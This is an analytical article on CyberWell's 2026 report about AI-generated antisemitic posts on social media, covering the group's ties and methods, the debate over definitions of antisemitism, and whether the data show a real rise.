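# CyberWell's 2026 report on AI-generated antisemitic content on social media

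## What is the CyberWell report, and who wrote it?

CyberWell's *AI-Generated Antisemitism* (2026) is a 48-page study of antisemitic images, videos and songs that people made with generative AI (software that produces new media from a written request) and posted on Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. Much of the report concerns the rules set by the platforms, the companies that make the AI tools, and governments. CyberWell, a nonprofit in Tel Aviv that monitors antisemitism online, announced the report on May 18, 2026.

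CyberWell's analysts collected 307 posts from January 2025 to February 2026 that they judged to be both AI-generated and antisemitic. The posts drew just over 30 million views, more than any previous CyberWell dataset, and about 2.8 million likes, comments and shares. When the analysts checked, 63.5% of the posts were no longer available. CyberWell considers that figure less reassuring than it looks because platforms often removed violent posts only after large audiences had seen them.

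The news release is less precise than the report. In the release, CyberWell (2026) rounded the dataset to 300 posts and implied that OpenAI had closed Sora, its video generator, because of "widespread misuse", whereas in the report it attributed the closure to a "broader business decision". Swindle (2026), in *Antisemitic AI Videos Target Children With Disney-Pixar Style to Push Holocaust Denial*, an article for the Jewish newspaper the Algemeiner, wrote that OpenAI reportedly wanted the computing power to train new models, which fits the report's explanation better. Swindle's article mostly relays CyberWell's findings and quotes nobody outside the organisation. Swindle also linked all the violent posts about particular events to the June 2025 war between Israel and Iran, but CyberWell's category also includes posts that followed attacks on Jews elsewhere.

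### CyberWell

Tal-Or Cohen Montemayor, an Israeli lawyer, founded CyberWell in 2022. Ilves (2025), in *Tracking Antisemitism Across Languages*, traced her change of career to the 2018 Pittsburgh synagogue shooting, which killed eleven people. According to *Can a company curb online Jew-hatred?*, an early profile by the Jewish news agency JNS, she launched the organisation in January 2022 and began collecting data in May, when the public database also opened. But the journalist Lee Fang found that the legal entity dates from 2021 and was first called the Global Antisemitism Research Center.

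The working method has changed little since CyberWell's first annual report, *The State of Online Antisemitism 2022* (2023). Software searches the five platforms, mainly in English and Arabic, for posts that are likely to be antisemitic. An analyst then decides whether each post fits the International Holocaust Remembrance Alliance's working definition of antisemitism (the IHRA definition). A second review identifies which of the platform's own rules the post breaks, on the theory that companies respond more readily to complaints that cite their own rules. CyberWell reports the post to the platform, adds it to the database and tracks how long it stays up. Anyone with a social media account can also use the database to find and report posts (CyberWell, 2025).

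CyberWell began as a small operation funded by private donors. Its first annual report lists a team of six, including the finance chief, and 3,320 posts vetted by the end of 2022, with more than 100,000 others awaiting review.

CyberWell has campaigned for policy changes since it began collecting data on antisemitic posts. In 2022 it supplied the data for the Adopt IHRA Coalition, some 180 groups that pressed Twitter to write the IHRA definition of antisemitism into its rules after Elon Musk bought the company. In its own first set of recommendations, CyberWell asked every platform to do the same. Six days before the AI report came out, CyberWell (2026) announced a formal partnership with the American Jewish Committee, an advocacy organisation. Some of CyberWell's work has had an academic publisher. Andre’ev, Mohammed and Portnoy (2025) wrote *Rise of Online Antisemitism in Arabic Six Months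 Post October 7* with its research team for George Washington University's Program on Extremism, which published the study with a notice that the views were the authors' own.

### From the prompt to the feed

Four tools recur in the report, and all work from a prompt, a description that the user types. OpenAI's Sora and Google's Veo turn the prompt into a short video. Grok Imagine, from Musk's company xAI, makes images and short videos. Suno makes songs with vocals and instruments. Most image and video models like these learn from very large collections of captioned pictures and clips. Given a prompt, they start from random visual noise and remove it in many small steps, each of which brings the picture closer to matching the description.

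Some tools also accept existing material. In one of CyberWell's cases, a user on X had Grok turn a real photograph from an election campaign into a video of an event that never happened.

Generative AI mainly reduces the skill and time needed to make this content. One person can now produce an animated film trailer or a song in minutes, without animators or a singer, and can try again if the first version is poor. CyberWell traced one song celebrating attacks on Israel, made with Suno, to a single creator and found it on every major platform it monitors. The companies that make these tools forbid hateful uses and build in safeguards (training, filters and checks meant to stop a model from producing such material). Some of these companies are also tied to the platforms that host the content. Google owns YouTube, and Grok belongs to the same corporate group as X, so on two of the five platforms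 the company responsible for removing a video may also have made the tool that produced it.

The user uploads the finished file like any other. Automated systems compare it with material the platform has already banned and estimate whether it breaks a rule. Unless they block it, the platform publishes it. A recommendation algorithm (the system that chooses which posts each user sees) then shows it to some viewers, and to more if they watch to the end or share it. TikTok's main feed consists largely of such recommendations, so a clip from an account with very few followers can reach a large audience there.

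A complaint can come at any point after that, from a user, the platform's own software or an outside organisation. A human or automated moderator then compares the post with the written rules and decides what to do. Removal is only one possible outcome. TikTok's rules bar demeaning stereotypes about protected groups from the recommended feed, and X, according to CyberWell, often limits an offending post's visibility but leaves it accessible. Removing a post does not undo the views it already has or delete copies on other accounts. An outsider who finds a dead link cannot always tell whether the platform removed the post or the user deleted it.

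A trusted flagger is an outside organisation whose reports go through a priority channel. Google's *View our partner programs* describes the company's version, the Priority Flagger Program, which gives flaggers a dedicated route for reporting content on Google and YouTube, priority in the review queue, and continuing discussions about the content rules. Google still decides whether to remove the content they report.

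CyberWell states in the AI report that it is a trusted partner and flagger for Meta (the owner of Facebook and Instagram), TikTok and YouTube, but does not list X. The YouTube role seems recent, since CyberWell's *Online Antisemitism 2024 Annual Report* (2025) lists only Meta and TikTok. In a biography of its founder published in March, CyberWell (2026) claims the status at "all major" platforms, but the AI report's narrower list is safer to rely on.

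CyberWell therefore grades companies that it also works with, and its own reports of posts affect the grades. According to the news release, the removal rates measure what platforms did after someone had reported the posts. They don't show what the platforms would have caught unprompted or how they would have responded to a report from an ordinary user. Older figures give some idea of the difference. Of more than 1,200 tweets that CyberWell vetted around the time of Musk's takeover, Twitter had removed 21% before CyberWell reported them and 35% afterwards. The reports probably account for part of that rise, though some of it may be due to the passing of time.

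The report shows little sign that CyberWell went easy on its partners, as YouTube comes out nearly as badly as X. Signs of self-interest are easier to find in the recommendations. CyberWell urges platforms to improve their moderation with the help of "subject-matter experts like CyberWell", and names itself as a possible collaborator for AI companies, for which it is already building tests of antisemitic output.

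### The dispute over independence

The journalists Fang and Poulson (2024) raised a more serious challenge in *Israeli documents show expansive government effort to shape US discourse*, a Guardian investigation of Voices of Israel. The Israeli government backs this company, formerly called Kela Shlomo and Concert, to counter criticism abroad. The article mentions CyberWell only briefly, as a group "led by former Israeli military intelligence and Voices officials".

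In July, Fang's *Pro-Israel Group Censoring Social Media Led by Former Israeli Intelligence Officers* described the connections in more detail. CyberWell's chief financial officer, Sagi Balasha, had been the first chief executive of what became Voices of Israel. One adviser, Amos Yadlin, had headed Israeli military intelligence. Another, Peter Lerner, was a spokesman for the Israeli army and a director of Keshet David, a research and intelligence company that had served as an arm of Voices. Cohen Montemayor had spent most of 2021 at a private intelligence firm whose head also ran Keshet David, and her manager there became a founding board member of CyberWell. Fang also reported that the three organisations used the same accountant and that CyberWell and Keshet David shared a $30,000 donation from a private foundation in 2021.

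CyberWell's public relations firm said in a statement to the Guardian, which Fang quotes, that CyberWell had received no "government funding whatsoever from any country" and that its leaders were "neither affiliated with nor compensated by" Voices. The firm asked for a correction. The two sides disagree about whether the reporters had sought comment beforehand. CyberWell removed the team page from its website, which Fang presents as scrubbing the record. CyberWell said that X users had attacked its analysts by name after the Guardian article and that it feared for their safety. CyberWell still describes itself on its website as an "independent non-profit, non-governmental organization".

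These accounts contradict each other less than their tone suggests. Several of the personal connections are beyond reasonable doubt because CyberWell published them. Its 2022 annual report names Balasha as finance chief and Yadlin and Lerner as advisers. It also records that CyberWell supplied data to Act-IL, an online pro-Israel campaign that Fang links to the Ministry of Strategic Affairs, which created Voices. A speaker's biography from ISCA (2024), an institute at Indiana University that studies antisemitism, lists the same ministry among the bodies for which Cohen Montemayor had provided analysis and consulting. The denial concerns money and present affiliation, and the articles don't show that the government paid or instructed CyberWell. Even the Guardian investigation says that private donors are the main funders of many pro-Israel advocacy groups, "most likely without foreign direction".

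How to describe CyberWell's ties to the government remains in dispute. Fang called it a "de facto spin-out" of a covert government effort. *Leak indicates billionaire funders of Israeli cyber campaign targeting anti-apartheid activists*, a 2025 article by Poulson that draws largely on hacked emails, calls it an "unofficial offshoot". The article also reports that Keshet David split from the government-backed company in January 2018, well before CyberWell existed. But Fang quotes the company's chairman as saying at the end of 2018 that the company still funded Keshet David and received its information. "Offshoot" seems too strong for what the documents show, but they do show that CyberWell's founding circle was drawn heavily from Israeli intelligence and state-backed advocacy, which a reader could not guess from the word "independent".

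The journalists object as much to what CyberWell asks platforms to remove. It has lobbied against the slogan "From the river to the sea" and for rules that treat some attacks on "Zionists" as attacks on Jews. Its influence is hard to establish. Fang (2024), in *TikTok to Ban Some Criticisms of Zionism Following Pressure from NGO*, reported Cohen Montemayor's claim that TikTok had privately agreed to follow the rule on "Zionists" that Meta adopted in July 2024. TikTok later confirmed that it had such a rule, but said it had introduced it early that year, before Meta's decision.

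The dispute matters for some of the data in the AI report and hardly at all for the rest. Who advises CyberWell doesn't affect whether a video existed or how many views its counter displayed. Outsiders can check part of the work because the report prints links to its examples, and CyberWell says it enters every verified post in the open database. But about 195 of the 307 posts were already gone, so outsiders can't check those on the platforms themselves.

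Affiliation could matter where the analysts had to use judgement, above all in deciding when a hostile post about Israel is a post about Jews. This dataset is less exposed to that problem than CyberWell's campaigns over slogans. About three quarters of the posts contain stereotypes or conspiracy claims about Jews, and a third call for or justify violence against them (a post can do both). Most people would recognise a cartoon mocking children in a concentration camp as antisemitic without sharing CyberWell's politics. But some of the material names Israel and not Jews. For example, several of the videos use an audio clip that blames Israel for the attacks of 11 September 2001. CyberWell counts that as antisemitic because it assigns collective blame to Israelis for a mass killing. Many people who dislike CyberWell would agree, but some would not. Readers would learn more about the data from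 an independent team's classification of a sample of such posts than from more facts about people's past employment.

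## What did CyberWell count as antisemitic?

CyberWell judged every post by the definition of antisemitism that IHRA, an intergovernmental alliance, adopted in Bucharest in May 2016. The definition describes antisemitism as "a certain perception of Jews" that can take the form of hatred, and adds that the resulting words and acts may target Jews or non-Jews, their property, or Jewish institutions (IHRA, 2016). It doesn't explain what the perception consists of, so classifying a post depends almost entirely on the eleven examples that follow the definition.

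The first four examples don't mention Israel. Example 1 is calling for, aiding or justifying violence against Jews in the name of a radical ideology or an extreme reading of religion. Example 2 is making dehumanising, demonising or stereotypical claims about Jews or their collective power, such as the myth of a world Jewish conspiracy. Example 3 is blaming Jews as a people for what one Jew, or even a non-Jew, did. Example 4 is denying the Holocaust.

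The other seven examples all mention Israel: accusing Jews or Israel of inventing or exaggerating the Holocaust (5); accusing Jewish citizens of putting Israel before their own country (6); denying Jews self-determination, for instance by calling the existence of a State of Israel racist (7); holding Israel to standards that nobody applies to other democracies (8); depicting Israel with the imagery of older antisemitism, such as the myth that Jews use Christian children's blood in rituals (9); comparing Israeli policy with that of the Nazis (10); and holding all Jews responsible for Israel's actions (11).

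According to CyberWell's *Policy Guidelines*, analysts file each post under one of the eleven examples, but in the AI report a post can carry several. Ten of the eleven appear in the dataset. CyberWell doesn't name the missing one and gives shares for only two. It applied Example 2 to 75.6% of the posts (about 232) and Example 1 to 33.2% (about 102), so at least 27 posts carry both labels and at most 75 carry neither.

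CyberWell's version of Example 1 is broader than the IHRA's. It includes any post that glorifies, justifies or calls for violence against Jews, whether or not the user invokes an ideology or a religion. That is sensible for short videos, whose makers rarely explain themselves.

Posts that mock the Holocaust don't fit neatly under the IHRA examples either. The Holocaust is the subject of 21.5% of the dataset, and CyberWell found more mockery in that group than outright denial. The IHRA examples deal with denying the genocide or accusing Jews of making it up, and a cartoon that makes fun of children in a camp need not do either. CyberWell's guidelines place some of this material under Example 1, on the grounds that anyone who justifies the Holocaust also justifies killing Jews, but laughing at the victims isn't quite the same as justifying their murder. The doubt is only about which example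 such a cartoon belongs under.

### CyberWell's two additions

CyberWell also uses two categories of its own. One is denying that violent events against Jews or Israelis happened. The other, "conspiratorial self-victimization", is claiming that Jews or Israelis staged or carried out an attack on themselves. One post in the AI report combines that claim with a fabricated picture of a man who was injured in the December 2025 shooting at Bondi Beach in Sydney. In the picture, he smiles while a woman paints blood on his face.

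CyberWell explains the additions in *Denial and Conspiratorial Self-Victimization in Antisemitic Discourse*, a study of 308 posts about the Hamas attack of October 7, 2023 and other attacks on Jews and Israelis. The IHRA examples mention only Holocaust denial. Example 3, on collective blame, concerns Jews accused of wronging others, whereas these posts accuse Jews of attacking themselves. The IHRA has not updated its list since 2016. Of the posts studied, 88% claimed that Jews were behind attacks on Jews. CyberWell's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists the same claim among the top three narratives of 2025, though it was not in the top three for 2024. In a January press release, CyberWell (2026) traced both denial of attacks and claims that Jews were behind them to Holocaust denial, which also rejects documented violence and blames its victims.

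The gap in the IHRA list is narrower than CyberWell suggests. A claim that Jews secretly kill their own people to win sympathy is a demonising allegation about Jews, which is what Example 2 describes. Yet the analysts recorded Example 2 alongside the claim in only 16% of the posts. The IHRA list is also explicitly open-ended, and scholars already had similar categories. An academic guide to antisemitic language by Krasni, Becker and colleagues has separate chapters on blaming Jews for antisemitism and on denying or playing down antisemitism. The new category is useful mainly for counting, because it lets CyberWell track one claim that would otherwise be lost in a category containing three quarters of all the posts.

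The denial category is harder to apply fairly. CyberWell's study includes a TikTok video about the violence against Israeli football fans in Amsterdam in November 2024. The speaker accepted that there had been a fight but objected to the word "pogrom" and to the idea that hatred of Jews had caused it. CyberWell presented the video as an example of denying violence or blaming its victims, but people can dispute the motive for an attack in good faith without denying that it happened. The AI report gives no figure for either added category, so outsiders can't tell how many of the 307 posts were counted only because of them.

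### Critics and defenders of the definition

The IHRA definition began as a tool for people doing roughly what CyberWell does. Its lead drafter was Kenneth Stern, then the American Jewish Committee's specialist on antisemitism. In *A Bad Deal*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, Stern recalls that monitors in different European countries had no common rule about which incidents to count. The European Union's monitoring centre on racism had a temporary rule that excluded attacks on Jews motivated by anger at the Israeli government rather than by stereotypes about Jews. When a Jewish school in Montreal was firebombed in 2004 in retaliation for Israel's killing of a Hamas leader, Stern pointed out to the centre's head that this rule would exclude the attack. Work on a new text began the following month.

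Stern (2023) explained in a letter to the United Nations that the drafters included examples about Israel because such statements tended to increase along with attacks on Jews. He compared the purpose to taking a society's temperature. The drafters did not intend the examples as a simple test of whether a particular speaker was antisemitic.

In testimony to Canadian senators, Stern (2025) objected that supporters had used the definition since 2010 as a de facto "hate speech" code, especially against teaching and political speech about Israel at universities. A federal judge in Texas reached a similar conclusion, finding that a governor's order that put the definition into university rules discriminated against a viewpoint. The judge gave the example of a student who calmly compares Israel's policies with those of the Nazis, a comparison that Example 10 of the definition covers.

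Example 9 of the IHRA definition covers the claim that Jews killed Jesus only when someone uses it to characterise Israel or Israelis. Stern (2025) overstates the definition's scope in *IHRA 101 for Administrators*, warning that it could apply to Christians who believe the Gospels because it lists the claim as "one of its non-Israel examples". Dov Waxman, a scholar of Israel, made a narrower criticism in a conversation with Stern published by UCLA. He described Examples 7 and 8, on self-determination and double standards, as the contentious ones and called Example 9 clearly antisemitic.

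Two groups have written alternatives to the IHRA definition. The Jerusalem Declaration on Antisemitism (2021), which more than 400 scholars have signed, defines antisemitism as "discrimination, prejudice, hostility or violence against Jews as Jews". The signatories object that seven of the eleven IHRA examples focus on Israel. Ten of their own fifteen guidelines do too, but five of those ten describe speech and action that is not antisemitic in itself, such as opposing Zionism, boycotting Israel or criticising it excessively. The Nexus Project's *The Nexus Document*, which an American task force first published in 2021, also gives examples of both antisemitic and legitimate statements about Israel. It does not treat disproportionate attention to Israel as proof of antisemitism.

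Defenders of the IHRA definition rely heavily on its wording. IHRA called it not legally binding, told users to consider "the overall context", and exempted criticism of Israel that resembles criticism of other countries. One supporter told The College Fix, an American news site about universities, that the definition is "a tool for understanding and identification", not a means of limiting speech.

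They also argue that any useful definition must deal with Israel. The American Jewish Committee (2020) said the drafters were responding to new forms of antisemitism, including demonising Israel and blaming local Jewish communities for its actions. In *The Working Definition of Antisemitism*, the committee calls understanding the threat the "obvious first step" in addressing it. A guide by the Antisemitism Policy Trust (2026), a British charity, tries to justify every clause of the definition. It also mentions that the European Parliament recommended the definition in 2017 to help police and courts, a use well beyond data collection.

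Defenders have been less careful about the rival texts. Most of the entries under "What Is Antisemitic?" in the Nexus document concern bigotry connected with Israel, but the Jerusalem Post opinion article *New definitions of antisemitism diminish the role of Israel and Zionism* accused its drafters of being untroubled by such bigotry.

Stern accepts that the IHRA text doesn't equate opposition to Zionism with antisemitism, but says the groups promoting it have not objected when officials apply it as if it did.

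CyberWell uses the definition to count posts, which is the purpose Stern had in mind. Even New Jewish Narrative's *IHRA Definition of Antisemitism* (2026), a critical briefing, allows for using the definition in academic research. But CyberWell also reports posts for removal and wants platforms to write the definition into their rules, which is much closer to what Stern opposes. The Texas ruling doesn't settle whether this second use is wise, since the American constitution restrains governments and not private companies. Because CyberWell reports posts, a doubtful classification can get someone's post removed, whereas in a purely statistical exercise it would only make a total slightly wrong.

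### Four posts, three definitions

The definitions differ less on this dataset than the debate over them suggests. One TikTok video shows a man in Orthodox Jewish dress making gold coins fly through the air. Example 2 covers it as a stereotype. The Jerusalem Declaration on Antisemitism describes caricatures of this kind, which give Jews big noses and associate them with wealth. The Nexus list deals with Israel and Zionism, but the core Nexus definition includes negative beliefs about Jews, so it covers the video too.

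The song about missile strikes on Tel Aviv is harder to classify, because Iran fired the missiles during a war, and gloating over an enemy country's losses, however cruel, isn't necessarily a statement about Jews. But the lyrics address "you Jews" and present the strikes as deserved punishment. Example 11, the Jerusalem Declaration and the Nexus Document all treat such collective blame as antisemitic.

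Without those two words, the agreement would weaken. CyberWell could still cite the IHRA's remark that antisemitism may target Israel as a "Jewish collectivity". Signatories of the Jerusalem Declaration could reply that political speech need not be measured or reasonable, although they also consider it antisemitic to deny Jews in Israel the right to exist and flourish. Someone applying the Nexus definition would have to decide whether the song recklessly provokes violence against Jews. A short clip could easily omit the address to Jews, which comes last among the lines CyberWell quotes from the song's first 55 seconds. CyberWell doesn't report how many of the posts include it.

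In the "promised 3,000 years ago" joke, a Jewish character takes something that isn't his and says it was promised to his people three millennia ago. The joke mocks the political argument that an ancient promise justifies a modern state, and it also mocks Jews as greedy. The Jerusalem Declaration allows people to reject the political argument. But in one of CyberWell's examples, an Orthodox man wheels a full trolley out of a supermarket without paying, which leaves out the political argument and keeps only the stereotype. Example 2 applies, and the declaration's guideline on sweeping generalisations supports the same conclusion. The Nexus Project's *Nexus Campus Guide* (2024) has a general rule that using an antisemitic trope is antisemitic, and adds that words can be antisemitic even if the speaker doesn't intend it.

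The definitions would probably lead to different judgments of a version in which an Israeli minister used the line to claim a hill in the West Bank. CyberWell might count that version as antisemitic too, since it objects to the joke partly as an attempt to "delegitimize" the Jewish connection to the land. Many signatories of the Jerusalem Declaration would see it as satire of a government.

Humour is hard to judge using any such list. Stern asks what a university should do about a visiting comedian who tells a Jewish joke, and mentions a US senator who said he had a list of about 400 Jewish comedians whose material might violate the IHRA definition. The Jerusalem Declaration allows the speaker's identity and intention to count as context, but an anonymous account posting AI videos gives little information about either.

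Oddly, the text that most directly covers the claim that Israel carried out the 9/11 attacks comes from critics of the IHRA definition. The IHRA's Examples 2 and 3 refer to Jews, so a claim that names only Israel fits them by extension. CyberWell says the claim blames Israelis collectively, which isn't quite what Example 3 describes. The Nexus Project lists as antisemitic indiscriminately blaming the world's suffering on "the maligning hand of Israel or Zionism". The signatories of the Jerusalem Declaration are more tentative, saying that grossly exaggerating Israel's influence can be a coded way of stigmatising Jews, depending on context. Their protection for evidence-based criticism of Israel wouldn't apply here, because there is no evidence for the claim.

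Context is hard to judge from the posts alone. CyberWell's dataset includes a number of videos that use the audio clip, but not the clip itself. Users often paired the clip with footage from games such as Minecraft, and some may have chosen it because it was popular. That motive would matter under the Jerusalem Declaration, which treats intention as part of the context, but much less under the Nexus guide.

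### How much of the dataset is contested?

The published figures allow only a rough estimate. Depictions of Jews as greedy appear in about 102 posts and Holocaust material in about 66, and nearly all of these should count as antisemitic under any of the three definitions. A few of the Holocaust posts could be arguable, since CyberWell's guidelines also treat comparisons between Israel and the Nazis as Holocaust hate speech, but the AI report describes these posts as mockery, denial and praise of Hitler. Critics of the IHRA definition also worry about such material. For example, the Nexus Project's *A Guide To Antisemitism On The New Instagram* (2026) covers AI-made antisemitic videos and numerical codes used by Holocaust deniers.

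Roughly one post in ten seems doubtful, though the true figure could be several percentage points higher or lower. Most of the doubtful posts are probably among the 65 or so about violent events, which include the Tel Aviv song, and among the conspiracy videos about Israel. Excluding every post about violent events and a dozen videos about 9/11 would remove a quarter of the dataset. That is surely too many, because some of the posts about violent events celebrate or justify attacks on Jews outside Israel, and the full song names Jews.

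The finding that AI-generated antisemitism mostly recycles old stereotypes would hold under even the strictest reading, but the figures on violence might not. If all 65 posts about violent events are classified under Example 1, removing them and the 9/11 videos would cut that category's share from 33% to about 16%. That would cast doubt on CyberWell's claim that violent content is more than twice as common in AI-generated posts as in its general data for 2025, although a stricter reading would also lower the figure for the general data.

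The report also contains no measure of how often CyberWell's own analysts agreed with each other. Researchers who classify texts usually have two people label the same items separately, then publish how often the labels match, corrected for chance matches. CyberWell may well have the data for this, since at least two analysts reviewed each item in its 2022 study, *The State of Antisemitism on Twitter*. In that study, software flagged nearly 40,000 tweets as probably antisemitic. The analysts checked 2,810 of them and confirmed 1,079, or 38%. If CyberWell's analysts rejected a similar proportion of the candidates for the AI dataset, a slightly stricter or more lenient team could have ended up with a noticeably different set of posts.

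## How were the posts collected, and do they show a rise?

CyberWell collected the posts with its usual search for antisemitism and also checked whether each one came from an AI tool. According to its 2022 Twitter study, CyberWell first gathers posts likely to include antisemitic material by searching for general terms, slang and code words for hatred of Jews, along with relevant images and videos. Software then uses a dictionary of antisemitic expressions to flag the posts most likely to be antisemitic, and analysts make the final decision. For the AI report, CyberWell also used "AI-powered detection tools", but it doesn't explain what they detect or how often they make mistakes.

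As in the Twitter study, analysts usually open only part of what the software flags. Cohen Montemayor told Jacobsen in an interview that the software flagged 548 posts related to Australia's 2025 election in the months before the vote, and that analysts reviewed a sample and confirmed 80 as antisemitic. According to CyberWell's *The Evolution of Online Antisemitism*, a submission to an Australian royal commission, the software has flagged hundreds of thousands of posts over the years, and analysts have confirmed more than 13,000. The database's contents therefore depend heavily on which posts a small staff chooses to open.

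A word-based search also finds a video with a hateful caption easily, but it may miss one with a harmless caption and a hateful picture. Cohen Montemayor described a similar weakness in the platforms' systems in a November 2026 interview with The Jerusalem Post, *Combating online antisemitism requires shift in strategy, CyberWell CEO says*. She said companies trained their moderation software on material made by people, and AI-generated antisemitism "doesn't look the same". CyberWell's own search presumably has some of the same trouble.

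CyberWell's analysts seem to have found some of the posts by following up material they already knew. When they found the song about missile strikes on Tel Aviv in June 2025, CyberWell flagged it to the platforms for removal at scale, which meant looking for copies. They also traced videos between accounts by their watermarks (marks in a file that show which tool, and sometimes which user, made it), and found one creator's mark on three TikTok accounts. One Instagram account supplied 17 posts, or 5.5% of the dataset. Following up known material is a sensible way to find posts for removal, but it favours posts like those the analysts have already seen.

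### Deciding what was AI-generated

The analysts identified AI-generated posts mostly by clues that any user could see. Some posts carried an AI label, a notice from the platform or the user that AI had made or altered the content. Others had the watermark of a tool such as Sora, or visible signs of synthetic imagery. Captions and reposts sometimes identified a video as AI-generated. If a post had no watermark, the analysts looked for a statement by the user. CyberWell doesn't report how many posts it identified by each clue, or how many it left out because the evidence was unclear.

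These clues work best when the person posting isn't trying to hide anything. Someone who crops out the watermark, ignores the labelling rules and chooses a realistic style could easily escape notice. AI-generated audio is even harder to identify because it has no visual flaws, such as misshapen hands. AI-written text has no visible flaws either, and every AI-generated example in the report is an image, a video or a piece of audio. The dataset probably contains too many openly artificial cartoons and too few convincing fakes. Sora's conspicuous watermark may also make it look more important than it is.

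The clues also change over time, which makes a trend hard to measure. Analysts can recognise more AI content as platforms label more of it, but fewer posts have obvious flaws as the tools improve. Readers can't tell from the report which effect was larger between January 2025 and February 2026.

An automated classifier would have different weaknesses. Gaba and De Cristofaro (2025), in *The Ethics of Generative AI in Anonymous Spaces*, started with about 900 images connected with 4chan, a lightly moderated anonymous forum. Their first program wrongly marked screenshots as AI-generated. They switched to a model that gives each image a probability of being artificial and kept those that scored above 0.85, which left 66 unique images. That model surely made mistakes too, but other researchers could run it on the same files, and it would apply the same standard to images from January and December.

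### Who and what the sample leaves out

CyberWell admits several limits. The posts are mainly in English, although the search also covered French and Arabic. The dataset includes only public posts on five platforms, so it leaves out anything people made with an AI tool but never posted there. New tools and ways of evading detection also appeared while the analysts were working.

CyberWell attributes the shortage of posts in other languages to AI-generated antisemitism being less common in them. That may be right, but weaker search terms in those languages would produce the same result. Arabic-speaking users were making AI videos about the conflict, though fake war footage isn't necessarily antisemitic. EDMO's *The First AI War*, an article from a European network of fact-checkers, traced a viral clip of Tel Aviv in ruins to an Arabic TikTok account that regularly produced scenes of imaginary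 destruction.

The report omits a more basic limitation, which is that the 307 posts are not a random sample. Its percentages therefore describe only the posts CyberWell found and are not estimates for all AI-generated antisemitic posts. The report also doesn't give monthly totals or the number of posts CyberWell's software searched.

X supplied 8.1% of the AI dataset, about 25 posts in fourteen months, compared with 37% of CyberWell's general dataset for 2025. CyberWell attributes the difference to X being mainly a platform for text. But CyberWell's *Iran, Incitement, and the Internet* (2025) reports that the Tel Aviv song alone appeared in 250,757 posts on X between June 19 and 25, 2025. CyberWell doesn't say whether that total includes reposts, or posts that only mentioned the song or condemned it. Even if nine tenths of the posts were excluded for those reasons, that week would have produced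 about a thousand times as many relevant posts as the AI dataset contains from X.

An advantage of a small dataset is that people can watch every video and debate what it means. Researchers who want to count posts usually use software to label them. *A Home for Hate* draws on 679,584 posts that OpenAI's model GPT-4o classified as antisemitic, some of them wrongly. The model scored 0.85 out of 1 on a standard measure of accuracy. CyberWell's report is closer to a collection of case studies, which is a reasonable approach but weak support for its claim about growth.

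### Five posts before June, 302 after

CyberWell calls mid-2025 a "significant turning point" for AI-generated antisemitism. Its main evidence is that 98.4% of the posts date from June 2025 or later. That is about 302 posts in nine months, or about 34 a month, compared with five posts in the previous five months, or one a month.

CyberWell writes in its summary that 98.4% of the posts were "posted" from June onward, but in its methods section that they were "identified" from June onward. If "identified" is accurate, the figure reflects when analysts found the posts, and some could be older. "Posted" is more likely, because CyberWell uses the figure to date the change in users' behavior.

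Even then, the count can't establish a rise in prevalence. The number of posts that CyberWell finds in a month is roughly N × p × s, where N is the number of posts on the platforms, p is the prevalence (the share of those posts that are AI-generated and antisemitic), and s is the chance that CyberWell finds any one of these. To isolate p, researchers have to keep the search effort constant, which fixes s, and they need a denominator, which supplies N. The choice of denominator matters because antisemitic AI posts could become more common among all posts while remaining the same share of AI-generated posts, if AI video of every kind was growing.

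Wiedemann and Wehrend (2026), in *The Surge of Anti-Semitism in German Social Media*, made a proper before-and-after comparison of text posts. They used the same list of words about Jews, Israel and Zionism to collect 125,718 German posts from Facebook and Telegram, covering the three months before and the three months after the Hamas attack of October 7, 2023. A language model sorted the posts into 26 categories of antisemitism. To check its accuracy, the researchers compared its labels with an expert's on about 800 posts. A second person labeled half of these, and the two people agreed about 86% of the time on whether a post was antisemitic.

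The number of antisemitic posts rose in every category on both platforms. But people were also writing far more about Jews and Israel in general, and 90% of the Telegram posts in the study date from after the attack. So Telegram posts about secret Jewish power increased in number but fell as a share of the discussion. The report on AI-generated posts has only counts, which on Telegram would have shown the surge in conspiracy theories but not their relative decline.

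### Could the rise be an illusion?

Deletion is one possible reason for the small number of early posts. If CyberWell searched for older material after the summer, it would have missed posts that had already been deleted. But at the later rate of 34 posts a month, the five months to May would have produced about 168 posts, and platforms and users would have had to delete 97% of them to leave only five. The removal rate for the whole dataset was 63.5%, even after CyberWell had reported the posts.

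More intensive monitoring is a better explanation, though some of what CyberWell reports is evidence against it. CyberWell says it has monitored AI-generated antisemitism regularly since the aftermath of October 7, 2023, so the subject was not new to its analysts in June 2025. Their total output also did not grow dramatically. The database passed 10,000 confirmed posts in January 2025, according to CyberWell (2025), and the submission to the royal commission in 2026 gave the total as a little over 13,000.

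CyberWell's *The State of Online Antisemitism 2025* (2026) allows a rough estimate of how many posts its analysts confirmed overall. It counts 185 posts about Holocaust denial and distortion, which make up less than 8% of the year's total, so the total was at least 2,300, or about 190 a month. If the analysts worked at an even pace and these totals include the AI posts, AI-generated material rose from about one in 200 confirmed posts to roughly one in six. A general increase in staff or effort can't explain that change in share.

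A shift in analysts' attention, combined with deletion, might account for most of the gap. The war with Iran, the success of the song and eventually the plan for a report on AI all gave analysts reasons to open AI-generated posts before others. CyberWell also joined YouTube's priority programme in the last quarter of 2025, then went back over the year's YouTube posts to report them again. If half of the 168 posts had vanished and analysts had been a tenth as likely to notice the rest, they would have found about eight, not far from the actual five. A tenfold change in attention is a lot to assume, particularly for an organisation that was already looking, but only a record of its searches could rule it out.

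Copies of the song have a limited effect on the count. CyberWell says the song accounts for "a significant share of the dataset" but doesn't give a number. Posts that use it should fall within the 65 or so about violent events, and removing all 65 would still leave 237 posts from June onward, or about 26 a month. Repetition is a more general problem, because many of the remaining posts also reuse a few jokes and formats. A few hundred posts that follow a handful of trends are weaker evidence of a broad change than the same number of unrelated posts.

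### The war and the new video tools

The war and the new tools are explanations of a different kind, because if either is right, the rise was real.

There is good evidence that open hostility to Jews increased during the war between Israel and Iran, from June 13 to 24, 2025. CyberWell counted posts on X containing a chant that recalls a seventh-century massacre of Jews at Khaybar, in what is now Saudi Arabia. Posts with the Arabic version rose from an average of 72 a day in the previous year to 296 a day during the war. Posts with the Farsi version, which refers to Zionists, rose from 7.5 a day to about 600. Unlike the AI figures, these come from a search for fixed phrases, with a year of earlier data for comparison. They still call for some caution, because CyberWell had given the earlier Farsi average as 15 two weeks before it published 7.5. The first calculation probably included the early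 days of the war.

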